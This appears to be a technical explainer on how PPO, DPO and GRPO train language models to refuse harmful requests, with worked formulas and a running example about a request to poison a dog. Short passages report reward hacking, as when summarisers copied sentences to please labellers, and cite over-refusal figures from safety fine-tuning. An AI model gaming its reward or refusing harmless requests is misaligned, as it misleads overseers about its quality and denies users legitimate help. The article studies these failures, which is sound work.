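# PPO and DPO in safety training for language models: what they cost and where they become unstable

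## Training a language model to be safe from compared answers

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two methods for training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers apply them late in training, once the model can already write fluent text, to teach it to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. With PPO, the model writes new answers throughout training and a second model scores each of them. DPO uses a fixed set of answers that people or other models have already compared, so it needs much less computation. Both methods optimise the same mathematical objective, but they differ in how much computation they need and in how training goes wrong. Training that goes wrong is usually called "unstable", a term that covers several largely unrelated problems.

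### The model as a policy

A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An answer is a chain of such choices, so its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, y_t the answer's t-th token and y_{<t} the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own actions. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) treats the language model as the policy, the next token as the action, and the prompt plus the tokens written so far as the situation.

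Suppose a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog without getting caught. The policy could refuse and suggest ways to deal with the barking, or it could name a poison and a dose. It assigns some probability to each answer. Safety training is meant to shift probability from the harmful answer to the safe one, but it rarely reduces the harmful answer's probability to zero.

Safety training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which compares several model families stage by stage, found that models acquire most of their safety during instruction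 tuning. They almost never refuse before this stage but do so reliably afterwards. But SFT only raises the probability of the tokens in the examples. It has no direct way to mark an answer as one to avoid, and the quality of a whole answer matters only in choosing the examples. Comparisons let training use judgments of whole answers and mark the worse ones as answers to avoid.

### From compared answers to a score

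A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the better one. People find such labels easier to give than marks out of ten. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found in early trials that their labellers could not assign consistent absolute scores, while experiments on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as scores. Ranking several answers at once also produces many pairs. Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine answers to rank, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The labels are noisy, though. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

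To turn the labels into something a policy can maximise, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

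If the refusal in the dog example scores 1.5 and the compliant answer scores −0.5, the gap is 2 and the formula predicts that labellers will choose the refusal 88% of the time. If the scores are equal, it predicts 50%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the prediction, so the scores have no natural zero, and DPO relies on this. The formula also treats all disagreement as noise around a single scale. If half the labellers firmly want a refusal and half firmly want an answer, as can happen with a question about drugs or weapons, the two answers get nearly equal scores, which don't show that the labellers were split into two camps.

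The scores themselves come from a reward model, a network that developers train on preference pairs to give any answer a number. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes the usual construction: take a language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that outputs one number at the last token of the answer. Training then minimises

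$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the rejected one. With the scores above the loss on the dog example is 0.13. Were the two scores the wrong way round it would be 2.13, and the training step would push them apart in the other direction.

A reward model of this kind cannot be much better than its labels. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues predicted the choices of the labellers who trained them 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which the labellers agreed with each other. A reward model also learns its labellers' priorities. These labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, even when a request was potentially harmful, and the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. For Llama 2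 (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety (Lambert and Timbers, 2026, *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*).

### The objective that PPO and DPO share

Given a reward model, it might seem enough to train the policy to score as high as possible. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from where the policy began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, write the objective as

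$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the policy's answers to prompts from a collection D. In the second term, π_ref is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. Beta sets how much each unit of divergence subtracts from the objective.

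In the dog example, suppose that only the two answers exist, with the scores given above, and that the reference model refuses 20% of the time. Its expected reward is then −0.1. A policy that always refuses has a reward of 1.5 and a divergence from the reference model of log(1/0.2), or about 1.61. With a beta of 0.05, the value in most of the PPO runs of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the penalty is 0.08, so always refusing scores 1.42 after the penalty, much better than the reference model. With a beta of 1, always refusing scores −0.11, slightly worse than the reference model, and the best policy refuses only about 65% of the time. The effect of a given beta therefore depends on the scale of the rewards. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* lowered beta to 0.0325 for larger reward models, on the reasoning that better reward models are harder to exploit.

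The penalty is needed mainly because the reward model learned from a limited range of answers, typically ones the SFT model wrote, and its scores become less reliable as the policy moves further from that range. If the reward model had learned to score apologetic openings highly, for example, a policy trained without a penalty could drift towards answering everything with paragraphs of apology. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps answers varied, whereas a policy trained only to maximise reward would settle on a single high-scoring one. In some of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, labellers judged only the style of a text, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic. But the penalty preserves the reference model's faults as well as its fluency. If the reference model had refused the dog request only 1% of the time, the penalty for teaching it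 always to refuse would have been 4.6 times beta instead of 1.6.

PPO optimizes this objective by sampling answers, scoring them and adjusting the policy in small steps. DPO reformulates the objective so that the policy can be trained directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

### What counts as safer

A model should refuse the request about the neighbour's dog but help someone who asks which garden plants are poisonous to dogs, though the two requests share much of their vocabulary. Safety training aims to teach both behaviours. A policy can easily learn one while getting worse at the other, so researchers need at least two numbers to describe the result.

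The safety rate is the share of answers that an evaluator judges safe. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer. The two rates add up to 100% when they are measured on the same harmful requests with the same evaluator. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that refuses every request has a safety rate of 100%, an attack success rate of 0% and an over-refusal rate of 100%.

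No developer would release a model that refuses every request, but milder over-refusal is common. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) for safety cut Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, from 65.5% to 34.3%. It also raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 59.6% on the safe prompts of XSTest, which sound dangerous but are harmless. The attack success rate alone would make the training look like a success. However, a model that refuses 60% of XSTest's safe prompts will refuse a far smaller share of everyday questions, because the XSTest prompts use borderline wording.

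The figures also depend on the prompts and the judge. On WildJailbreak, where harmful requests are often disguised, the same fine-tuning lowered attack success only from 55.5% to 47.8%. The judge is often another model. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), for example, used a classifier called WildGuard to decide which replies to XSTest counted as refusals. Rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both the prompts and the judge are the same.

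Training metrics cannot substitute for any of these rates. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a Portuguese-language model with one billion parameters, trained with DPO until it ranked the good refusal above the bad answer in nearly every training pair. When it then generated its own responses, it refused none of 16 harmful requests it had not seen before. The model and the test set were both small, but zero refusals is a clear failure.

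### From PPO to its successors

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI designed PPO for simulated robots and Atari games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). In the same year, other researchers showed that human comparisons could serve as the reward for such tasks. Ziegler and colleagues combined the two in 2019 to train a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. With 5,000 comparisons, they trained it to match a style of writing well enough that people preferred its text to the original model's 86% of the time.

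InstructGPT made this the standard procedure in 2022, with SFT first, then a reward model, then PPO. The full procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The safety gains were smaller. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did no better on tests of social bias.

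DPO followed in 2023, with experiments on models of up to six billion parameters. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) returned to sampling answers during training, but with less computation than PPO. PPO trains a second network, the value model or "critic", to predict the score an unfinished answer will get. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, drops that network and compares each answer's score with the average for several answers to the same prompt. GRPO was developed on mathematics, but DeepSeek soon applied it more widely, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits it with bringing a general-purpose model closer to human preferences.

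By 2026 few developers relied on one method alone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he has kept up to date, divides current practice into SFT, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. *WildTrace* (October 2026) likewise lists SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical ingredients and describes GRPO as widely used. According to the June survey by Lambert and Timbers, Olmo 3, an open model from December 2025, went through SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4, instead train many specialist models and then teach a single student model to match them. The student generates its own answers, and training pulls its token probabilities towards those of the relevant specialist.

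These published recipes now rarely use PPO in its original form, but its central idea, learning from scored samples, remains common. As a result, much of the recent research on the stability of such training uses GRPO or related methods on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. No program can check in the same way whether a refusal was right, so results from mathematics should be applied to safety training with some caution.

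### Five things called instability

Rafailov and colleagues described RLHF as "a complex and often unstable procedure" and their own method as stable. Whether they were right depends on the meaning of the word, because researchers use it for at least five problems with different causes and different remedies:

- A run can collapse, meaning that reward or answer quality drops suddenly or for good during training, as when Schulman and colleagues removed every limit on the size of PPO's updates and a simulated robot ended up worse than one moving at random.
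- Results can depend on settings or chance: Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same beta and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, and Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found over about 240 runs that the ranking of methods changed with the size of the model.
- The safe answer can lose probability even as DPO's training loss improves, because the loss depends on the gap between the preferred and the rejected answer, and the gap can widen while both become less likely.
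- The policy can exploit the reward, raising its score without giving better answers, as may have happened when the summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences and so pleased labellers who used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.
- Behaviour learned in training can fail later, under new kinds of request or after further training: in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), models lost some of the refusals they had learned in SFT when they went on to DPO, or to GRPO on number puzzles.

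## How PPO changes the model, step by step

PPO runs in rounds of sampling answers from the policy, scoring them and adjusting the policy. The next round's answers are sampled from the updated policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* used 64 prompts per round, with one answer each, and about 900 updates per run.

### From one score to a reward for every token

Suppose the batch contains the request about the neighbour's dog, and the policy refuses. As the policy generates its answer, the software records the probability of each token for the later update. The reward model then gives the finished answer a single score, 1.5 in the earlier example. Reward models score answers cut off by the length limit unpredictably, so *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gave such answers a large negative reward, such as −10, instead of the model's score.

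PPO treats each token as a separate action, so every token needs a reward. The score goes to the last token, and each token, including the last, carries its own part of the KL penalty:

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.41, and with a beta of 0.05 the deduction is 0.02. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model receives a small bonus. The total deduction per answer, averaged over the policy's answers, equals beta times the KL divergence, which is the penalty in the objective that PPO and DPO share.

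### Estimating each token's advantage

A score of 1.5 doesn't show whether any particular token was a good choice. If the policy always refuses this request, 1.5 is the usual result. PPO therefore uses the advantage, which measures how much better a token turned out than the policy's average behaviour at that point. The value model, V, estimates that average by predicting the total reward still to come from an unfinished answer. Ouyang and colleagues started their value model as a copy of the reward model, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* did the same.

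The standard formula comes from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, who developed it for simulated walking robots:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The situation s_t is the prompt plus the tokens before t, and V is zero once the answer has ended. The original formula also discounts later rewards, but language-model training almost always omits the discount. Each δ is the change in the expected total after one more token. Lambda, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly later changes count towards the current token.

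At the start of training in the dog example, the expected score is −0.1, so an accurate value model predicts −0.1 before the answer begins. Suppose the first token is "Sorry" and the prediction jumps to 1.3. The final score is 1.5, so the remaining tokens add only 0.2 in total. Ignoring the KL penalty, the advantage of "Sorry" is 1.4 if lambda is 0 and 1.6 if lambda is 1. The later tokens get much smaller advantages because the first token had already made a refusal very likely.

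With a low lambda, the estimate relies on the value model's predictions, so any error in them distorts the update. With a high lambda, it relies on the scores the answers received, which vary by chance. More samples average out chance variation but don't remove a systematic error. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tried lambdas of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with comparisons about helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward rose with lambda. They attribute this to a fine-tuned language model already putting most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, which makes its results vary less than those of an untrained robot.

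### The clipped update

The simplest update would raise the log-probability of each token in proportion to its advantage. That is correct only for the policy that wrote the answers, and after one such update the policy is a slightly different one. To take several updates from the same batch, PPO multiplies each advantage by a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

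Here π_θ is the policy with its current parameters θ, and π_old is the policy that sampled the answers. If a token had a probability of 0.20 under π_old and has 0.30 under π_θ, its ratio is 1.5, so it counts 1.5 times. Every ratio is 1 at the start of a round.

The denominator is the sampling policy, as in the original formula from Schulman and colleagues, and Ahmadian and colleagues state explicitly that it is not the reference model. The appendix of *Unpacking DPO and PPO* writes the reference model there, presumably as a slip in notation. The sampling policy and the reference model are the same only in the first round, when the policy is still a copy of the SFT model. Taken literally, the appendix's formula would remove the incentive to raise a token's probability more than 20% above its SFT level, so a refusal token that started at 0.20 would stall at around 0.24 however long training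 lasted.

Without a limit, several updates on one batch can push the ratios very far from 1. PPO therefore maximises the clipped objective, averaged over all the sampled tokens:

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. With the usual ε of 0.2 the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. For a token that had a probability of 0.20 at sampling, the objective and its effect are:

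| Probability now | Ratio | Advantage +1 | Advantage −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5, pushes it up | −0.8, no gradient |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 1.0, pushes it up | −1.0, pushes it down |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 1.2, no gradient | −1.5, pushes it down |

When the token's probability is 0.30 and its advantage is +1, the objective stays at 1.2 even if the probability rises further, so the gradient is zero. With an advantage of −1, the minimum is −1.5 rather than −1.2. The objective still falls as the probability rises, so the gradient pushes the token's probability back down.

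During or after the policy update, PPO trains the value model to reduce the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The updated policy then becomes π_old and generates new answers for the next round.

### What the asymmetry means for a harmful answer

A token that begins a harmful answer can become more likely during a round even though its advantage is negative. All tokens share the same parameters, so an update that makes "Here's how" more likely after a cooking question may also make it more likely after the dog request. If PPO clipped the ratio without taking the minimum, the objective would stay at −1.2 and would not correct the increase. Taking the minimum keeps the correction, which grows with the ratio.

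The basic formula does not limit that correction, so a token with a very large ratio can dominate an update. Some software therefore adds a second limit for negative advantages. Lambert reports that verl, a widely used training library, sets this limit at a ratio of 3 by default. If a harmful token's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.70, its ratio would be 3.5, and until the next round the limit would remove the gradient that pushes its probability down.

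Clipping also slows the suppression of a harmful token. Once the token's probability has fallen from 0.20 to 0.16, its gradient stops for the rest of the round. If every round stopped exactly at the limit, the probability would take about ten rounds containing that prompt to fall to 0.02. The policy would then write the token only once in fifty attempts, and an answer that the policy doesn't sample has no advantage, so it contributes nothing to the update. The probability of an unsampled answer can fall only indirectly, as other answers become more likely.

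By the same arithmetic, a refusal that starts with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.012 in the first round and needs more than 20 rounds to reach 0.5. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper end of the range to 1.28 so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster.

### Clipping limits one update, the KL penalty limits total drift

Clipping compares the policy with its own state at the start of the round, whereas the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, which usually stays the same throughout training. The probability of a refusal token could rise from 0.20 to 0.24, 0.29, 0.35, 0.41 and then 0.50 over five rounds without leaving the clip range. The token would then be 2.5 times as likely as under the reference model, and at a beta of 0.05, the KL deduction each time the policy wrote it would have risen from zero to about 0.05.

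The KL penalty doesn't set a hard limit either. A large enough gain in reward outweighs it, even if that gain comes from a mistake in the reward model.

### Why clipping guarantees little

PPO's predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), set an explicit limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) describes solving that constrained problem at every update as highly inefficient. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that clipping approximates TRPO's constrained update with less computation. Schulman and colleagues claimed only that clipping "removes the incentive" to leave the clipping range.

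Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability ratio outside the range, but the ratio can still leave it. A single large step can overshoot the limit, since clipping takes effect only after the ratio has left the range. A token beyond the limit has no gradient of its own, but updates for other tokens can push its ratio further out. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm*, Zhu and Rosendo (2020) attribute some of PPO's instability on simulated robots to the sudden flattening of the objective, and they replace the flat section with a smooth function.

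The limit also applies separately to each sampled token. If all 20 tokens of a short answer become 1.2 times as likely, the whole answer becomes about 38 times as likely, even though every ratio is still within the range. Ratios are computed only for prompts in the batch, so an update on requests about poison could change how the model answers questions about medicine in ways that clipping wouldn't detect.

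Clipping also works the same way on safe and harmful text. If the reward model scores a harmful answer higher than the alternatives, the clipped objective makes that answer more likely, in the same limited steps it would use for a refusal. Any safety in the trained model has to come from the rewards and the prompts.

How much clipping matters depends on the setting. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. The average score was 0.82 with an ε of 0.2, 0.76 with 0.1 and 0.70 with 0.3, compared with −0.39 without clipping. For language models, Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected the loss less than 5% of the time on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to the reward.

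Clipping has no effect if each batch gets only one update, because every ratio is still 1 when the software computes the gradient. This was true of the main PPO runs in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which used all 64 answers in a batch once, in a single update. Shao and colleagues also made one update per batch when they introduced GRPO. In such runs, the learning rate limits the size of each step, as does any cap on the gradient's overall size. Lambert gives one to four updates per batch as common practice, so clipping affects only some runs.

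### Doing without the value model

The value model is typically as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory and compute. It is also hard to train because, as Shao and colleagues point out, it has to be accurate at every token, while the reward model usually scores only the last one. Two simpler methods instead sample several answers to the same prompt and use their scores to estimate the score the policy normally gets.

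The older one builds on REINFORCE, a basic method that multiplies the log-probability gradient of an answer by its reward minus a baseline. In REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

R_i is the score of answer i minus its KL penalty, and k is the number of answers. RLOO treats the whole answer as one action, without a probability ratio or clipping. Ahmadian and colleagues argue that this fits the problem better, since only complete answers get a score. In their experiments, plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, and RLOO beat both PPO and DPO. These win rates measure overall preference, not safety.

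GRPO keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but calculates the advantage from a group of G answers:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers the dog request four times, and a judge scores two refusals 1 each and two harmful answers 0 each. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the GRPO advantage is +1 for each refusal and −1 for each harmful answer. Ignoring the KL penalty, the RLOO advantages are +0.67 and −0.67.

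GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. "Sorry" and the last full stop of a refusal both get +1, whereas PPO's value model could concentrate the credit on "Sorry". The original GRPO formula also averages over the tokens of each answer before averaging over the group, so a token in a 20-token refusal has ten times the weight of a token in a 200-token refusal with the same score. DAPO and another variant, Dr. GRPO, change the averaging to remove this difference.

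GRPO also puts the KL penalty directly in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward. Shao and colleagues describe an iterative version that periodically resets the reference model to the current policy. After each reset, the penalty limits only the drift since that reset, not the total drift from the original model.

### When nearly every answer is a refusal

If all four answers score 1, each score equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula becomes zero divided by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows standard practice and sets all the advantages to zero, so the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy. Four scores of 0 have the same effect, even though all four answers were harmful.

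As safety training succeeds, most groups become unanimous. If a policy refuses a harmful prompt 99% of the time, 96% of groups of four answers contain only refusals. With groups of 64, the size Shao and colleagues used for mathematics, 53% still do. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives a rule for how many answers a prompt needs when scores are 0 or 1. Under this rule, getting within 10% of the gradient from a very large group takes about 5 answers for a prompt with an even split, and about 126 for a prompt the policy refuses 99% of the time.

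*PAPO* (2026) measured the effect on reasoning problems marked right or wrong, not on safety. During training of Qwen2.5-7B, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as accuracy levelled off. Refusal training on plainly harmful requests could reach that point sooner, because many models already refuse most of them after SFT.

GRPO gives a rare harmful answer a large negative advantage. In a group of 64 with one harmful answer, that advantage is −7.9, while each refusal gets +0.13. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, so the same harmful answer would get only −0.98. Even in GRPO, though, the prompt's total effect on the policy is about a quarter of what it would be if the group were split evenly between harmful answers and refusals.

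When every answer in a GRPO group gets the same reward, the rewards produce no update. This may be harmless on a prompt that the policy has truly learned to refuse, but the KL penalty can still change the policy. If the reference model refused less often, the penalty pulls the policy back towards fewer refusals. In principle, the refusal rate could fall until harmful answers reappeared in the groups and the rewards took effect again. Many recent reasoning runs omit the penalty and so avoid this pull.

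Unanimous groups are a bigger problem when the policy is consistently wrong. If a disguised harmful request gets a harmful answer in every sample, GRPO has no reward signal to correct it. The same happens if the policy always refuses to say which garden plants are poisonous to dogs. PPO may do better here, because its value model learns from many prompts and may predict a higher score than this prompt usually gets. The bad answers would then have negative advantages until the value model learned to predict their low scores.

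DAPO discards unanimous groups, whether all right or all wrong, as *RLVP* (2026) notes. This keeps groups with no training signal out of the batch, but the policy learns nothing from the discarded prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends either discarding these groups or using a reward with more than two levels, and advises developers to track the share of unanimous groups from the first step. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used a graded reward, in which another model scored answers to safety prompts on a five-point scale for both safety and helpfulness. A refusal that suggests ways to deal with the barking can then score higher than a bare "no".

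Graded scores restore a signal, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes their scale. Three refusals scored 5 and one scored 4 get the same advantages, +0.58 and −1.73, as three refusals scored 1 and a harmful answer scored 0. The update would discourage a slightly curt refusal as strongly as it would discourage instructions for poisoning a dog. With a reward model that gives continuous scores, even four near-identical refusals at 1.49, 1.50, 1.50 and 1.51 would get advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, so updates to a policy that already refuses reliably could end up fitting noise in the scores.

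## How DPO removes the reward model and the sampling

DPO avoids PPO's sampling and scoring because Rafailov and colleagues algebraically solved the objective that the two methods share. They derived the policy that maximises this objective for any given reward, then rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of its optimal policy. This allows preference pairs to train the policy directly.

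### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt, some algebra puts the objective in another form:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

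Z(x) depends on the reference model and the reward but not on the policy being trained, so training can change only the divergence between π and π*. That divergence is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy. Its probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), then divided by Z(x) so that the probabilities add up to 1.

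This formula gives the 65% refusal rate stated earlier for the dog example with a beta of 1. The refusal starts at 20% and scores 1.5, so it gets 0.2 × e^1.5, or 0.90. The harmful answer starts at 80% and scores −0.5, so it gets 0.8 × e^−0.5, or 0.49. They add up to a Z of 1.38, and 0.90 divided by 1.38 is 0.65.

With two possible answers, this takes a minute on a calculator. For a real model, Z is a sum over every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 answers that are 20 tokens long. PPO avoids computing this sum by sampling answers.

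### From the reward to a loss

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

With the numbers above, the refusal's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.65. The log of that ratio is 1.18, and adding the log Z of 0.32 gives 1.5.

Z is still in the formula, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, and two answers to the same prompt have the same Z. It therefore cancels:

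$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

The last step is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in place of π* and fit it to the labels with the same loss that trains a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

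averaged over the pairs. The quantity m is the margin. Beta times the log-ratio for one answer is its implied reward, so the policy acts as its own reward model. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that this form excludes no preferences a Bradley-Terry reward model could express: any reward function can be shifted, by an amount that depends only on the prompt, until it has this form for some policy.

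For each pair, DPO requires the log-probability of both answers under the policy and under the reference model, which makes four values. Each is the sum of the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens.

### What the gradient does

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[g_w - g_l\big]$$

Here g_w is the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability under the policy, and g_l is the same for the rejected answer. Training moves against the gradient of the loss, so each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down, although the preferred answer can still end up less likely. The factor σ(−m) is the weight of the pair. Suppose that beta is 0.1, the refusal's log-probability has risen by 2 relative to the reference model, and the harmful answer's has fallen by 3. The margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3), or 0.5. The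 second row of the table shows this case:

| Change in preferred answer's log-probability | Change in rejected answer's | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| −3 | +2 | −0.5 | 0.974 | 0.622 |
| +5 | −25 | 3.0 | 0.049 | 0.047 |

DPO's gradient gives the most weight to pairs that the implied reward ranks wrongly and little weight to pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler method without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

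"Ranked wrongly" refers to the implied reward, not to the policy's own probabilities. If the refusal in the dog example rises from 20% to 40%, its ratio to the reference model is 2, while the harmful answer's is 0.75. The margin is then positive, although the policy still gives the harmful answer 60% of the time. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this "premature satisfaction". But with a beta of 0.1, the weight has only fallen from 0.50 to about 0.48, so the pair still counts almost as much as it did at the start.

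### How DPO differs from SFT and from PPO

SFT on the preferred answers would use only the first half of the bracket in the gradient. It would make the refusal more likely, and the harmful answer would lose probability only because probabilities must sum to 1. DPO pushes the harmful answer down explicitly. If both answers open with "I understand that barking is stressful", SFT would reinforce that opening, whereas in DPO the gradients for those tokens cancel, and DPO starts adjusting probabilities at the first token where the answers differ.

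PPO can catch faults that develop during training. If the policy starts producing answers that refuse and then name a poison anyway, PPO will sample some of them, and the reward model can give them low scores. DPO can't detect such answers unless its dataset happens to contain similar ones. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) points out that PPO can also train on prompts that have no labelled answers.

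### What the derivation assumes

In theory, DPO and PPO lead to the same policy. This holds in a real run only if preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data covers the answers that matter, the model can represent π*, and training reaches the minimum of the loss.

PPO and DPO differ least in their use of the Bradley-Terry assumption. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, proves that DPO's best policy matches the one RLHF would reach with a Bradley-Terry reward model, even when real preferences don't fit that model. The proof requires that a best-fitting reward with finite scores exists. If labellers fall into two groups with opposing preferences, both methods misrepresent their preferences in the same way.

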